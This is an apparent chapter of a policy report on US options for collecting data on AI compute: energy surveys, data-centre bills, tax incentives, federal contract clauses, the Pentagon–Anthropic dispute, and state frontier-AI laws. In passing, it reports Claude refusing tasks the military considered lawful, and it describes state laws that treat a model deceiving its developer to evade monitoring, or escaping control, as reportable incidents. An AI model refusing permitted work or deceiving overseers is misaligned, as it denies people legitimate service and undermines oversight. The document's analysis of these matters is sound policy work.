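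The survey counts a campus of buildings that share power and cooling as one data centre, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A developer could therefore not avoid the threshold by dividing a site into small buildings. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. The proposal does not specify whether companies would have to respond, although EIA had earlier planned a mandatory survey.

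For now, EIA does not require data centres to report on themselves. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mainly concerns energy permits and the cost of the electricity grid. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that utilities will instead have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately. EIA must revise Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, to collect the figures.

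Collecting electricity data from utilities avoids much of the work of finding data centres and persuading them to reply, because utilities already measure what their customers use. However, it misses electricity that data centres generate for themselves, and a utility's total for all its data centres may not identify individual ones.

Sources disagree about which sites the law's pricing rules cover. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives a 20-megawatt threshold for the bill the Senate passed. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that the signed law sets no consumption threshold for computing facilities eligible for the new transmission rates and lets federal energy regulators decide which customers qualify.

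### The Texas audit

A government can learn much more from companies when they need something from it, as Texas has shown. The state's audit of data-centre projects has more than 250 questions, including some about ownership, tax breaks and other financial help. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the audit covers 461 projects that have requested at least 25 megawatts. An energy researcher at the University of Houston told the station that developers would find the survey very intrusive.

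About 95% of the projects replied anyway. The governor's pause on new data centres probably persuaded many developers to answer.

Developers were much less willing to make their answers public. The grid operator asked for permission to publish them for each project, and only six had agreed by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The operator thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. Texas could ask so widely because it has the police power, which a federal agency lacks.

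### Bills that would require environmental reports

The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 (S.1475) would amend the Clean Air Act so that EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could collect annual figures on electricity use from data centres and cryptocurrency miners. Data centres would also report who supplies their electricity and any long-term contracts to buy it. The utilities that serve them would report too, which would let officials compare the two sets of figures.

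The government would use the data to set fees, so an error could cost a company money. Setting fees gives the reports a practical purpose, as the tax did for the Harrison Act's order forms, but it also gives companies a reason to understate what they use.

Two matching bills from June 2026, H.R. 9183 in the House and S.4727 in the Senate, would cover sites that house equipment for training or running AI models and have a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to EPA every year, and EPA would publish the reports without confidential commercial information.

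A 2024 version of the bills would have created only a voluntary reporting system. Under the new bills, EPA would first ask an operator to correct a failure to report, and could impose a penalty if the report was still missing six months after its due date. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the House bill gives no dollar amount for the penalty and authorises no extra funds. EPA would therefore have to staff enforcement from its existing budget.

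Senator Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) is stricter. He announced it in July 2026 alongside S.5061, his bill on government access to frontier models. It would cover any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not the site handles AI. The owner of a new site would have to report its expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. Owners of existing sites would have to file within 180 days of enactment and then every year.

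The reports would also describe greenhouse gas emissions, cooling efficiency, long-term power contracts, backup generators and how far the buildings are from the property line. The Energy Department and EPA would publish them online. A company that negligently failed to report properly could face fines of up to $50,000 a day, or $100,000 if it did so knowingly or filed a materially misleading report.

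The bill would also void confidentiality clauses that prevent companies from disclosing the required information. Data-centre developers often ask utilities and local governments to sign confidentiality agreements, so many reports might be incomplete if those agreements stayed in force. King & Spalding advises companies to write exceptions for federal disclosure into their leases, utility contracts and financing documents.

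The bill's fines are large, but they may not be enforceable in every state. States could choose to receive the reports and impose the fines, but the bill does not name a federal agency to do so in states that decline. A company in one of those states could argue that nobody had authority to fine it, so reporting there might be nearly voluntary. Congress could fix this by naming a federal agency, such as the Energy Department.

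None of these bills is known to have passed by early December 2026. Democrats will control the House from January, which may make it more likely to pass mandatory environmental reporting.

### Withholding a tax benefit

S.5054 would also deny the bonus depreciation tax break to most AI data centres that lack a gold or platinum certificate from LEED, a green-building rating system, or from an approved equivalent.

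A business that buys long-lasting equipment normally deducts the cost from its taxable income over several years, which is called depreciation. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct much or all of the cost in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the business gets the tax saving sooner and can invest the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025) makes the same point about a similar deduction for energy-efficient buildings.

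Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips and pays tax at the federal corporate rate of 21%. If it deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $21 million in tax immediately. If it deducts a fifth each year, starting now, it saves $4.2 million a year for five years. With money worth 8% a year to the company, those five savings are worth about $18.1 million today. Losing the bonus would therefore cost it about:

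$21 million − $18.1 million = $2.9 million

This simplifies the real depreciation schedule but gives a fair idea of the scale. For the 100,000-chip cluster in earlier examples, which would cost $3 billion, the loss would be about $87 million.

Withholding a benefit like this is legally safer for Congress than imposing a fine. To impose a fine, Congress needs a power that covers the company's conduct, and the government has to prove a violation. A deduction only reduces an income tax that Congress already has the power to collect. The Supreme Court has long described deductions as a matter of "legislative grace". In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), it held that Congress did not have to subsidise a group's lobbying through tax-deductible donations, even though the group had a right to lobby.

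Congress can't use tax benefits to punish people for exercising their rights. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against California after it denied a property-tax exemption to veterans who refused to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. Requiring a certificate that a building is energy-efficient as a condition of a tax benefit raises no comparable problem.

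A challenger could argue that losing $2.9 million differs little from paying a fine of that amount. They could also compare the depreciation rule to the child labour tax in *Drexel Furniture*, since both make a company's tax bill depend on whether it meets a detailed standard. But the child labour tax took an extra tenth of a company's annual profits, while an uncertified data centre would only return to the ordinary depreciation schedule. The data centre's owner would also have broken no law, and the Supreme Court counted the same point in favour of the insurance payment in *NFIB v. Sebelius*.

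A company can decline the benefit, however. If Congress offered bonus depreciation only to developers that filed compute reports, a developer with valuable secrets might give up the $87 million. Most developers would probably file, since the report would cost little to prepare. The incentive would disappear if a later Congress ended bonus depreciation for everyone, much as the firearms registry lost its main legal support when the tax fell to zero.

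The only information about AI that the tax part of S.5054 would produce is the share of a facility used to develop or run it. An "AI data center" must have at least one graphics processor, the type of chip most developers use for AI, and that share must be at least 20%. Owners would have to work out the share to know whether they needed a certificate, but the bill does not specify whether to measure it by floor space, electricity or chips. Tax returns are also confidential, so an official concerned with AI safety might never see the figure.

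### Doubts about federal power over data centres

In May 2026, analysts warned that bills on data centres' energy use could lead to long legal disputes. *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) describes the extent of federal authority over data centres as untested. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, predicted that states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would sometimes both claim authority, leaving courts to decide.

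These doubts mainly concern how the Federal Power Act divides electricity regulation. States regulate the prices that homes and businesses pay, while the federal commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The law signed in December deals with the costs that data centres impose on other customers, so it may produce the disputes Peskoe expected.

Congress can probably use its commerce power to require data centres to report their electricity use, because electricity flows across state lines and a large data centre can affect supplies and prices over a wide area. A reporting duty would not take any pricing decisions away from the states. An off-grid site that generates all its own power has a weaker link to the interstate electricity market. But it may buy gas from other states and sell computing across the country, and under *Raich* a court could consider the combined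 effect of such sites on interstate commerce.

The limits of the agencies' existing statutes are likely to matter more. EIA can demand energy information, and EPA's Clean Air Act powers concern pollution. In 2023, members of Congress who wanted EPA to use those powers on cryptocurrency miners based their case on sites that emitted more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. Neither agency has an obvious power to ask what a model can do or how its developer tested it.

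### From megawatts to chips

An energy report can still give a rough idea of how much computing a site could perform. The Congressional Research Service cites a study in which a system with eight advanced graphics processors drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a large model, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling and other building equipment add to this. If they add 40%, an assumption that suits a reasonably efficient site, each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A 25-megawatt data centre could then run:

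25,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 18,000 chips

The estimate depends heavily on how much power goes to cooling and other equipment. If they used as much power as the computers, as in the rougher estimate near the start, 25 megawatts would support fewer than 13,000 chips. If they used only 20% as much, it would support about 21,000. S.5054 would require owners to report this ratio, so officials could replace the assumption with a real figure.

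At 40% utilisation, the chips at each power threshold would need the following time to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting threshold for a training run:

| Power threshold | Where it comes from | H100-class chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt, without cooling | EIA-872 | 1,000 | 8 years |
| 25 megawatts | S.5054 | 18,000 | 162 days |
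| 50 megawatts | H.R. 9183 and S.4727 | 36,000 | 81 days |
| 140 megawatts | Equivalent of the 2024 cluster threshold | 100,000 | 29 days |

Any site above the 2024 cluster threshold would therefore be well above the bills' power thresholds, at least with chips of this kind. A single site below 25 megawatts would need a run of more than five months to cross the training threshold.

Coverage depends heavily on whether the threshold is 25 or 50 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports that a Harvard-led team used satellite images and building maps to confirm 403 large American data centres, with a median capacity of 36 megawatts. A 50-megawatt threshold would miss more than half of them. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 report that training one large model required 25.3 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt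 threshold would also miss a site built only for that run. The satellite data ended in April 2025, and many newer sites are much larger.

How much computing a data centre gets from its electricity also depends on its chips. The older Nvidia A100 performs a little over half as many operations per watt as the H100. An official estimating compute from electricity use would therefore need to know the type of chip, which none of the bills clearly requires owners to report.

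In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate national data-centre electricity use from shipments of computing equipment and models of how much power each device draws. This is the reverse of estimating compute from electricity use. Shipment records would probably be a better basis for estimating compute than electricity meters, since they can show which chips a company bought.

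### What an energy report leaves out

Under S.5054, officials would learn where every large data centre is, how big it is and whether it is growing. They would also get at least six months' notice of each new one. This would be useful because the government has no complete list of large sites. But officials can already find many of these sites using satellite images, and the reports would not name the developers using the chips. The owner of a rented building may not know what its tenants are doing, and a tenant may rent its machines to someone else.

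An energy report may not show that a site handles AI. One 2024 estimate put AI's share of data centres' electricity at 10% to 20%. H.R. 9183 and S.4727 would help because only AI sites would file, but neither bill distinguishes training a model from answering users' questions.

Annual totals make it harder still to spot a training run. The 29-day run on 100,000 chips would use about 97 gigawatt-hours. If the site operated at full power all year, it would use about 1,230 gigawatt-hours, and the run would account for only 8% of that. The owner would report the same total if the chips had run a chatbot all year.

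Hourly electricity figures might reveal more, because chips tend to run near full power during training, while chatbot use rises and falls with demand. But a busy cloud company can also draw steady power by filling quiet hours with other work, and a cryptocurrency mine can do so for weeks. Officials could use hourly data to decide which sites to examine more closely, but they would have to ask the owner what a site was running.

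### Adding safety questions later

Energy reports could support AI safety by showing officials which sites to ask about. An official could take every site above 100 megawatts from the public reports under S.5054, identify the companies that use them, and send those companies a compute survey under the Defense Production Act. This would be more reliable than finding large clusters through press reports and company announcements.

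EIA's own survey would be much less useful for this. The agency plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish only totals. That statute generally bars officials from using a company's answers to regulate or investigate it. A safety agency could learn from the totals how quickly the industry was growing, but it couldn't use them to find a particular cluster. The restriction protects companies from having their answers used for other purposes and probably encourages honest answers, so weakening it to help a safety agency could make the energy figures less accurate.

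EIA could probably add some questions about computing, because the number and type of chips affect electricity use and the 2026 pilots already asked about servers. It would have to explain in its application to OMB why the answers were useful for energy statistics, which would be much harder for questions about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Each approval lasts no more than three years.

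Congress has more freedom. It could amend S.5054 in a few lines to require reporting of the number and type of AI chips and the names of the largest customers, and the commerce power would probably cover those requirements as well as the existing ones. Congress would need to exempt this information from the bill's publication rule, because a public list of the country's largest AI clusters and their users could help spies and saboteurs. It should also name a federal agency that can use the information for safety and impose the fines.

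## Reporting as a condition of federal contracts

Congress would have to pass a law to add AI chips and customers to an energy report. The President may be able to collect this information sooner by having agencies require it in their contracts for AI and cloud services, because setting terms for the government's own purchases takes less legal authority than regulating an industry. But the requirement would apply only to federal contractors and any suppliers the contract covers, and companies could avoid it by declining the business.

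Those contractors include some of the most important AI companies. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its main purchasing list. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* notes that developers had also offered their models to agencies through the cloud platforms of Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers.

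### The Procurement Act and *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*

Congress passed the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, after a government commission found "shocking instances of wasteful practices" in federal buying. The Act created GSA and lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out. Its purpose, stated in the opening section, is to provide an "economical and efficient system" for procurement. Courts disagree about whether the President may issue any directive that serves this purpose, or may only tell officials how to use the powers that other sections of the Act give them.

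The leading case for the broader view arose from an order President Carter issued in November 1978, when inflation was high. The order told agencies to make contractors certify that they were following "voluntary" wage and price standards, which generally limited pay rises to 7% a year. It applied to contracts worth more than $5 million, which together made up about $50 billion of federal purchases. A company that broke the standards could lose its contract and become ineligible for others. Labour unions sued, arguing that Congress had not given the President this power.

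The D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979) upheld the programme by 6 votes to 3. The majority read "economy" and "efficiency" to include the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys. They accepted that some contracts might go to higher bidders, but reasoned that lower inflation would reduce the government's costs overall, which gave the programme a "sufficiently close nexus" to the Act's goals. The majority added that they were not giving the President a "blank check".

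They also argued that the standards were voluntary despite how much money was at stake, because nobody has a right to a government contract and companies that dislike the terms can sell to someone else.

The same court later applied the test generously. In 2003, it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices telling workers about their rights over union dues, although the order might have increased the government's costs. But an order that conflicts with another statute is invalid even if it is sufficiently connected to efficiency. In 1996, the court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

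According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough to justify a requirement on contractors. The Institute for Law & AI relied on this lenient test when it predicted in a memorandum that courts would probably uphold an order adding safety conditions to all federal AI contracts. Rulings by several appeals courts since the pandemic have made that prediction less certain.

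### The vaccine and minimum-wage cases

In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to require contractors to follow pandemic safety guidance, which included vaccinating their employees. The order covered most contracts above $250,000 and subcontractors at every level. It also applied to employees who did no government work but shared a workplace with someone who did.

The Eleventh Circuit concluded in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) that the Act probably did not authorise the mandate. Judge Grant accepted that vaccination might reduce absences and make contractors more efficient. She held that this was not enough, because a statement of purpose does not give the President power and he may direct agencies only to do what the Act's specific provisions already let them do.

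One of those provisions lets an agency restrict bidders "only to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs of the executive agency", unless another law authorises the restriction. The court read the Act as letting agencies set standards for what they buy, but not general health standards for the people who make it. It also applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorisation from Congress.

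Other appeals courts found different limits. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the Act did not let the President control the medical decisions of contractors' employees. The Sixth Circuit held in 2023 that the Act let him make the government's own purchasing more efficient but not reorganise how contractors ran their workforces. Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled on it.

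A second dispute concerned Biden's order that contractors pay at least $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit upheld the order in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it that November. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that none of the Act's operative provisions authorised a minimum wage. The court also rejected the idea that the President could adopt any purchasing rules he liked, according to JD Supra's *Federal Contractors in Flux*.

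Dorsey & Whitney (2024) counted the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits against a broad presidential power and the D.C., Fourth and Tenth in favour. The division is less clear than that count, because the Fifth Circuit upheld the contractor minimum-wage order in February 2025. That ruling suggests that even a court that rejected the vaccine mandate may accept a duty on the contractor itself. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025.

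A reporting duty falls on the contractor and is much less intrusive than compulsory vaccination. It would also cost far less than a pay rise for thousands of workers. However, the Eleventh Circuit's main question would still be whether the agency needs the information for what it is buying.

*Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) concerned the public release of employment data that contractors had to file with the government. The Supreme Court found that the Procurement Act was "not concerned with public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information". The decision is therefore a stronger argument against publishing compute reports than against collecting them.

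### The emissions disclosure rule

The closest example of large-scale corporate reporting through procurement is a climate rule that never took effect. In November 2022, the Biden administration proposed requiring federal contractors to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, arguing that climate risks could disrupt the government's suppliers and raise its costs.

A contractor that had received more than $7.5 million in federal contracts in the previous year would have had to report emissions from its own operations and from the energy it bought. A contractor that had received more than $50 million would also have had to report significant emissions from elsewhere in its supply chain and from the use of its products, disclose its climate-related financial risks, and set emissions reduction targets for an outside body to validate. A contractor that failed to comply could have become ineligible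 for new contracts.

Those thresholds measured sales to the government rather than pollution, so a large polluter with $7 million in contracts would have been exempt. A compute rule with the same thresholds would exempt a developer that had 100,000 chips but sold little to the government. A better rule would apply a compute threshold to every contractor that sells AI services, whatever the value of its contracts.

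The proposal also required companies to change their behaviour as well as report information. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, the government could have defended the emissions reporting more easily than the reduction targets, but it would still have had to explain why it needed emissions figures from, for example, a company that sold it office software.

The administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025, days before Trump took office and more than two years after its publication. No court had ruled on it. The delay shows that procurement is not always a quick way to require reporting. The proposal would have amended the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for nearly all federal purchases, and such changes usually require public comment and agreement among several agencies.

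In 2011, the Obama administration drafted but never issued an order requiring contractors to disclose certain political spending. The Congressional Research Service notes that the draft raised additional questions because it resembled legislation Congress had considered but not enacted. A compute-reporting clause might raise the same questions if it copied one of the AI bills now before Congress.

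### Federal AI contract terms from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the Biden administration used procurement mainly to manage the risks of AI that agencies bought. In a memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain the documentation and test results they needed to judge a system, especially one that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with guidance that kept some risk controls for high-impact uses but gave more weight to faster purchasing, competition and American-made AI.

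That July, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that followed two "unbiased AI principles". Under these principles, models should seek the truth and not favour ideological positions.

GSA then drafted a standard contract clause. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from the 2025 purchasing guidance. According to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026), contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract and accept unannounced government tests for bias and ideological neutrality. The draft would also have banned foreign AI components and given the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose".

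After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. The draft pulled back from the broad licence and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) notes that the draft's duties would still have reached model developers who had no contract with the government.

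GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor's own back-office AI is generally exempt. The clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

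Under the clause, a contractor has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data and must then send daily updates until it resolves the problem, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The contractor also has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request. It must also give notice of changes to the model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). These reports mainly concern the product and the government's data, not the size of training runs or the number of chips a company owns.

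The language on ideology is weaker than in June. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. However, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test models for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model's use at any time.

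Critics doubt that officials will apply the clause neutrally. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *'Hallelujah'* that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The test is probably lawful as a procurement standard because it concerns the quality of what the government buys. Its vagueness is more of a practical problem than a legal one, since a company may change its model for all customers to avoid losing federal ones.

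The clause took effect about seven and a half months after GSA released the first public draft. GSA used a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition rules, and can rescind the deviation without Congress. It says formal rulemaking will follow.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to try to make Anthropic lift its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That September, they began to disagree over terms for putting Claude on a military AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

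The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's term, and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

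The designation ended a contract and also bars other defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The label had usually applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

The department argued that the military could not depend on a supplier that might build a model to refuse tasks the department considered lawful and necessary. It cited occasions when Claude had refused requests, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that today's AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic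 also claimed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found it both invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the government's actions reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

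On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" to include controlling how a product works. Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges accepted that its intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

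Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems better, since the phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list about sabotage and malicious tampering. Under the majority's reading, many ordinary software suppliers could qualify as risks, because they also limit what customers can do and change their products through updates. The department had a legitimate interest in software that works when soldiers need it, but it could have protected that interest by buying from another company.

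Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court is not known to have decided on the request by early December.

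Companies may not be able to simply decline federal terms. When Anthropic did so in this dispute, the consequences extended to its business with other defence contractors. The 2018 law would not obviously apply to a refusal to report compute, because withholding a figure does not change how a model works. Still, developers might reasonably fear that an agency with enough buying power would find another way to penalise them.

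The government's purpose in setting AI contract terms can change quickly. In less than two years, it went from using contracts to reduce AI risks to using them to remove a supplier's own safety restrictions. A later administration could reverse this just as easily.

### What a compute clause could contain

A compute reporting clause would be legally safest if it covered the product the agency was buying. It could require a developer selling a chatbot to an agency to report how many operations it used to train the model, which compute provider it rented from, and where the chips were. These facts help the agency judge the security of the model and the reliability of its supplier, so even the Eleventh Circuit would probably accept the requirement.

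The agency could also ask for advance notice of large training runs that might affect its service. Suppose a developer uses 120,000 chips to serve federal and other customers, and plans to put 100,000 of them into the 29-day training run described earlier. Only 20,000 would be left to answer users' questions for a month. The court in *Kahn* included "availability" among the factors in economy and efficiency, so the agency has an ordinary commercial reason to want a warning.

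A duty to report all of the company's clusters and training runs, including those unrelated to government work, would be harder to defend. Under *Kahn*, the President could argue that officials need a full picture of an industry on which many agencies depend. The Eleventh Circuit would probably ask why a particular agency needed that information to buy a particular service. A requirement that a cloud company name its private customers would be even harder to defend, except where those customers shared machines with the government and could put its data at risk.

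The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could also require contractors to report purchases and sales of AI chips. Federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners provide some precedent, since they include clauses on tracking and reporting ozone-depleting chemicals. But Congress had separately regulated those chemicals in the Clean Air Act, and no comparable statute covers compute.

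The institute also proposes forbidding contractors to do business with companies that don't follow the same rules. This would cover developers with no federal contracts, because few could train a large model without dealing with a major chip or cloud company. The institute calls the idea novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably hold up in court. That prediction seems optimistic outside the D.C. Circuit, since the restriction would regulate private dealings that have little to do with what the government buys.

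Even a modest clause would need careful drafting. It should cover corporate affiliates, because otherwise a company could sign its contracts through a subsidiary that owns few chips. It should also keep the reports confidential, given *Chrysler*. The Paperwork Reduction Act would normally apply too, as it did to the survey of cryptocurrency miners.

The penalties could be much stronger than those under the Defense Production Act. An agency could end a company's contract for failing to report. A company that knowingly lied to get paid could also owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act if the lie was material to the payment. If a false compute report led an agency to overpay by $10 million, the company could owe $30 million before penalties.

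The main argument for using contracts is speed. A GSA clause already requires incident reports, and the agency could add a few questions on training compute without waiting for Congress. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell to the government, and company-wide reports from these three could cover a large share of the country's rented computing power. Questions limited to the services they provide to federal agencies would reveal much less but are the most likely to survive a lawsuit.

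A later president could remove the clause just as quickly. New administrations have ended every presidential policy described here that they disliked, from the contractor minimum wage to the 2024 AI guidance, without a vote in Congress. Contracts already signed would keep the clause until the parties changed them, but an agency could agree to drop it or stop enforcing it. Congress could make the duty last longer by writing it into a procurement statute, as it did when it required service contractors to pay at least the federal minimum wage. That would also remove the doubt about the President's power, but it would require a new law, which the presidential route avoids.

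## State AI laws and federal pressure through funding conditions

A federal contract clause covers only companies that want the government's business. A state can require reports from any developer whose models people use within its borders, because its police power doesn't depend on a purchase or a tax. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for the largest AI developers. All three use compute to decide which developers are covered, but they mostly require safety plans and incident reports, and none expressly requires a developer to report how much compute it used. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws with lawsuits and threats to broadband funding, and Congress is considering whether to override those laws.

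### Who the laws cover

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold.

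All three laws add the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left open whether to combine them. All three state laws would cover the developer in the earlier example, which crossed the threshold only if both stages counted.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue that raised $3 billion and bought 100,000 chips could cross the compute threshold in a month and still be exempt from most of the duties. It would have to publish some basic facts about its model on release and report serious incidents, but the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

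### What developers publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing something such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The developer can be fined for not following its own framework.

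When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. The internal-use summary matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

The definition of a reportable incident requires harm in some cases but not others. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model.

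| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
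| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened a registration portal, which OpenAI and Anthropic must use by 1 January. Large developers must name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the system. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing.

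The Act does not expressly let officials refuse a company that files properly and pays, so its filing requirement is closer to registration under the Harrison Act than to a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, compared with at least $100,000 a day for withholding a model under Senator Warner's bill.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer then publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

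### Compute as a threshold

The laws do not explicitly require developers to report training compute, chip numbers or cluster locations. Officials can infer from a filing that a company has started or completed at least one training run above 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois will publish the names of the companies that file. But the published lists will not distinguish a company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations from one that used 25 times as many. A compute provider that trains no frontier models has no duties under these laws.

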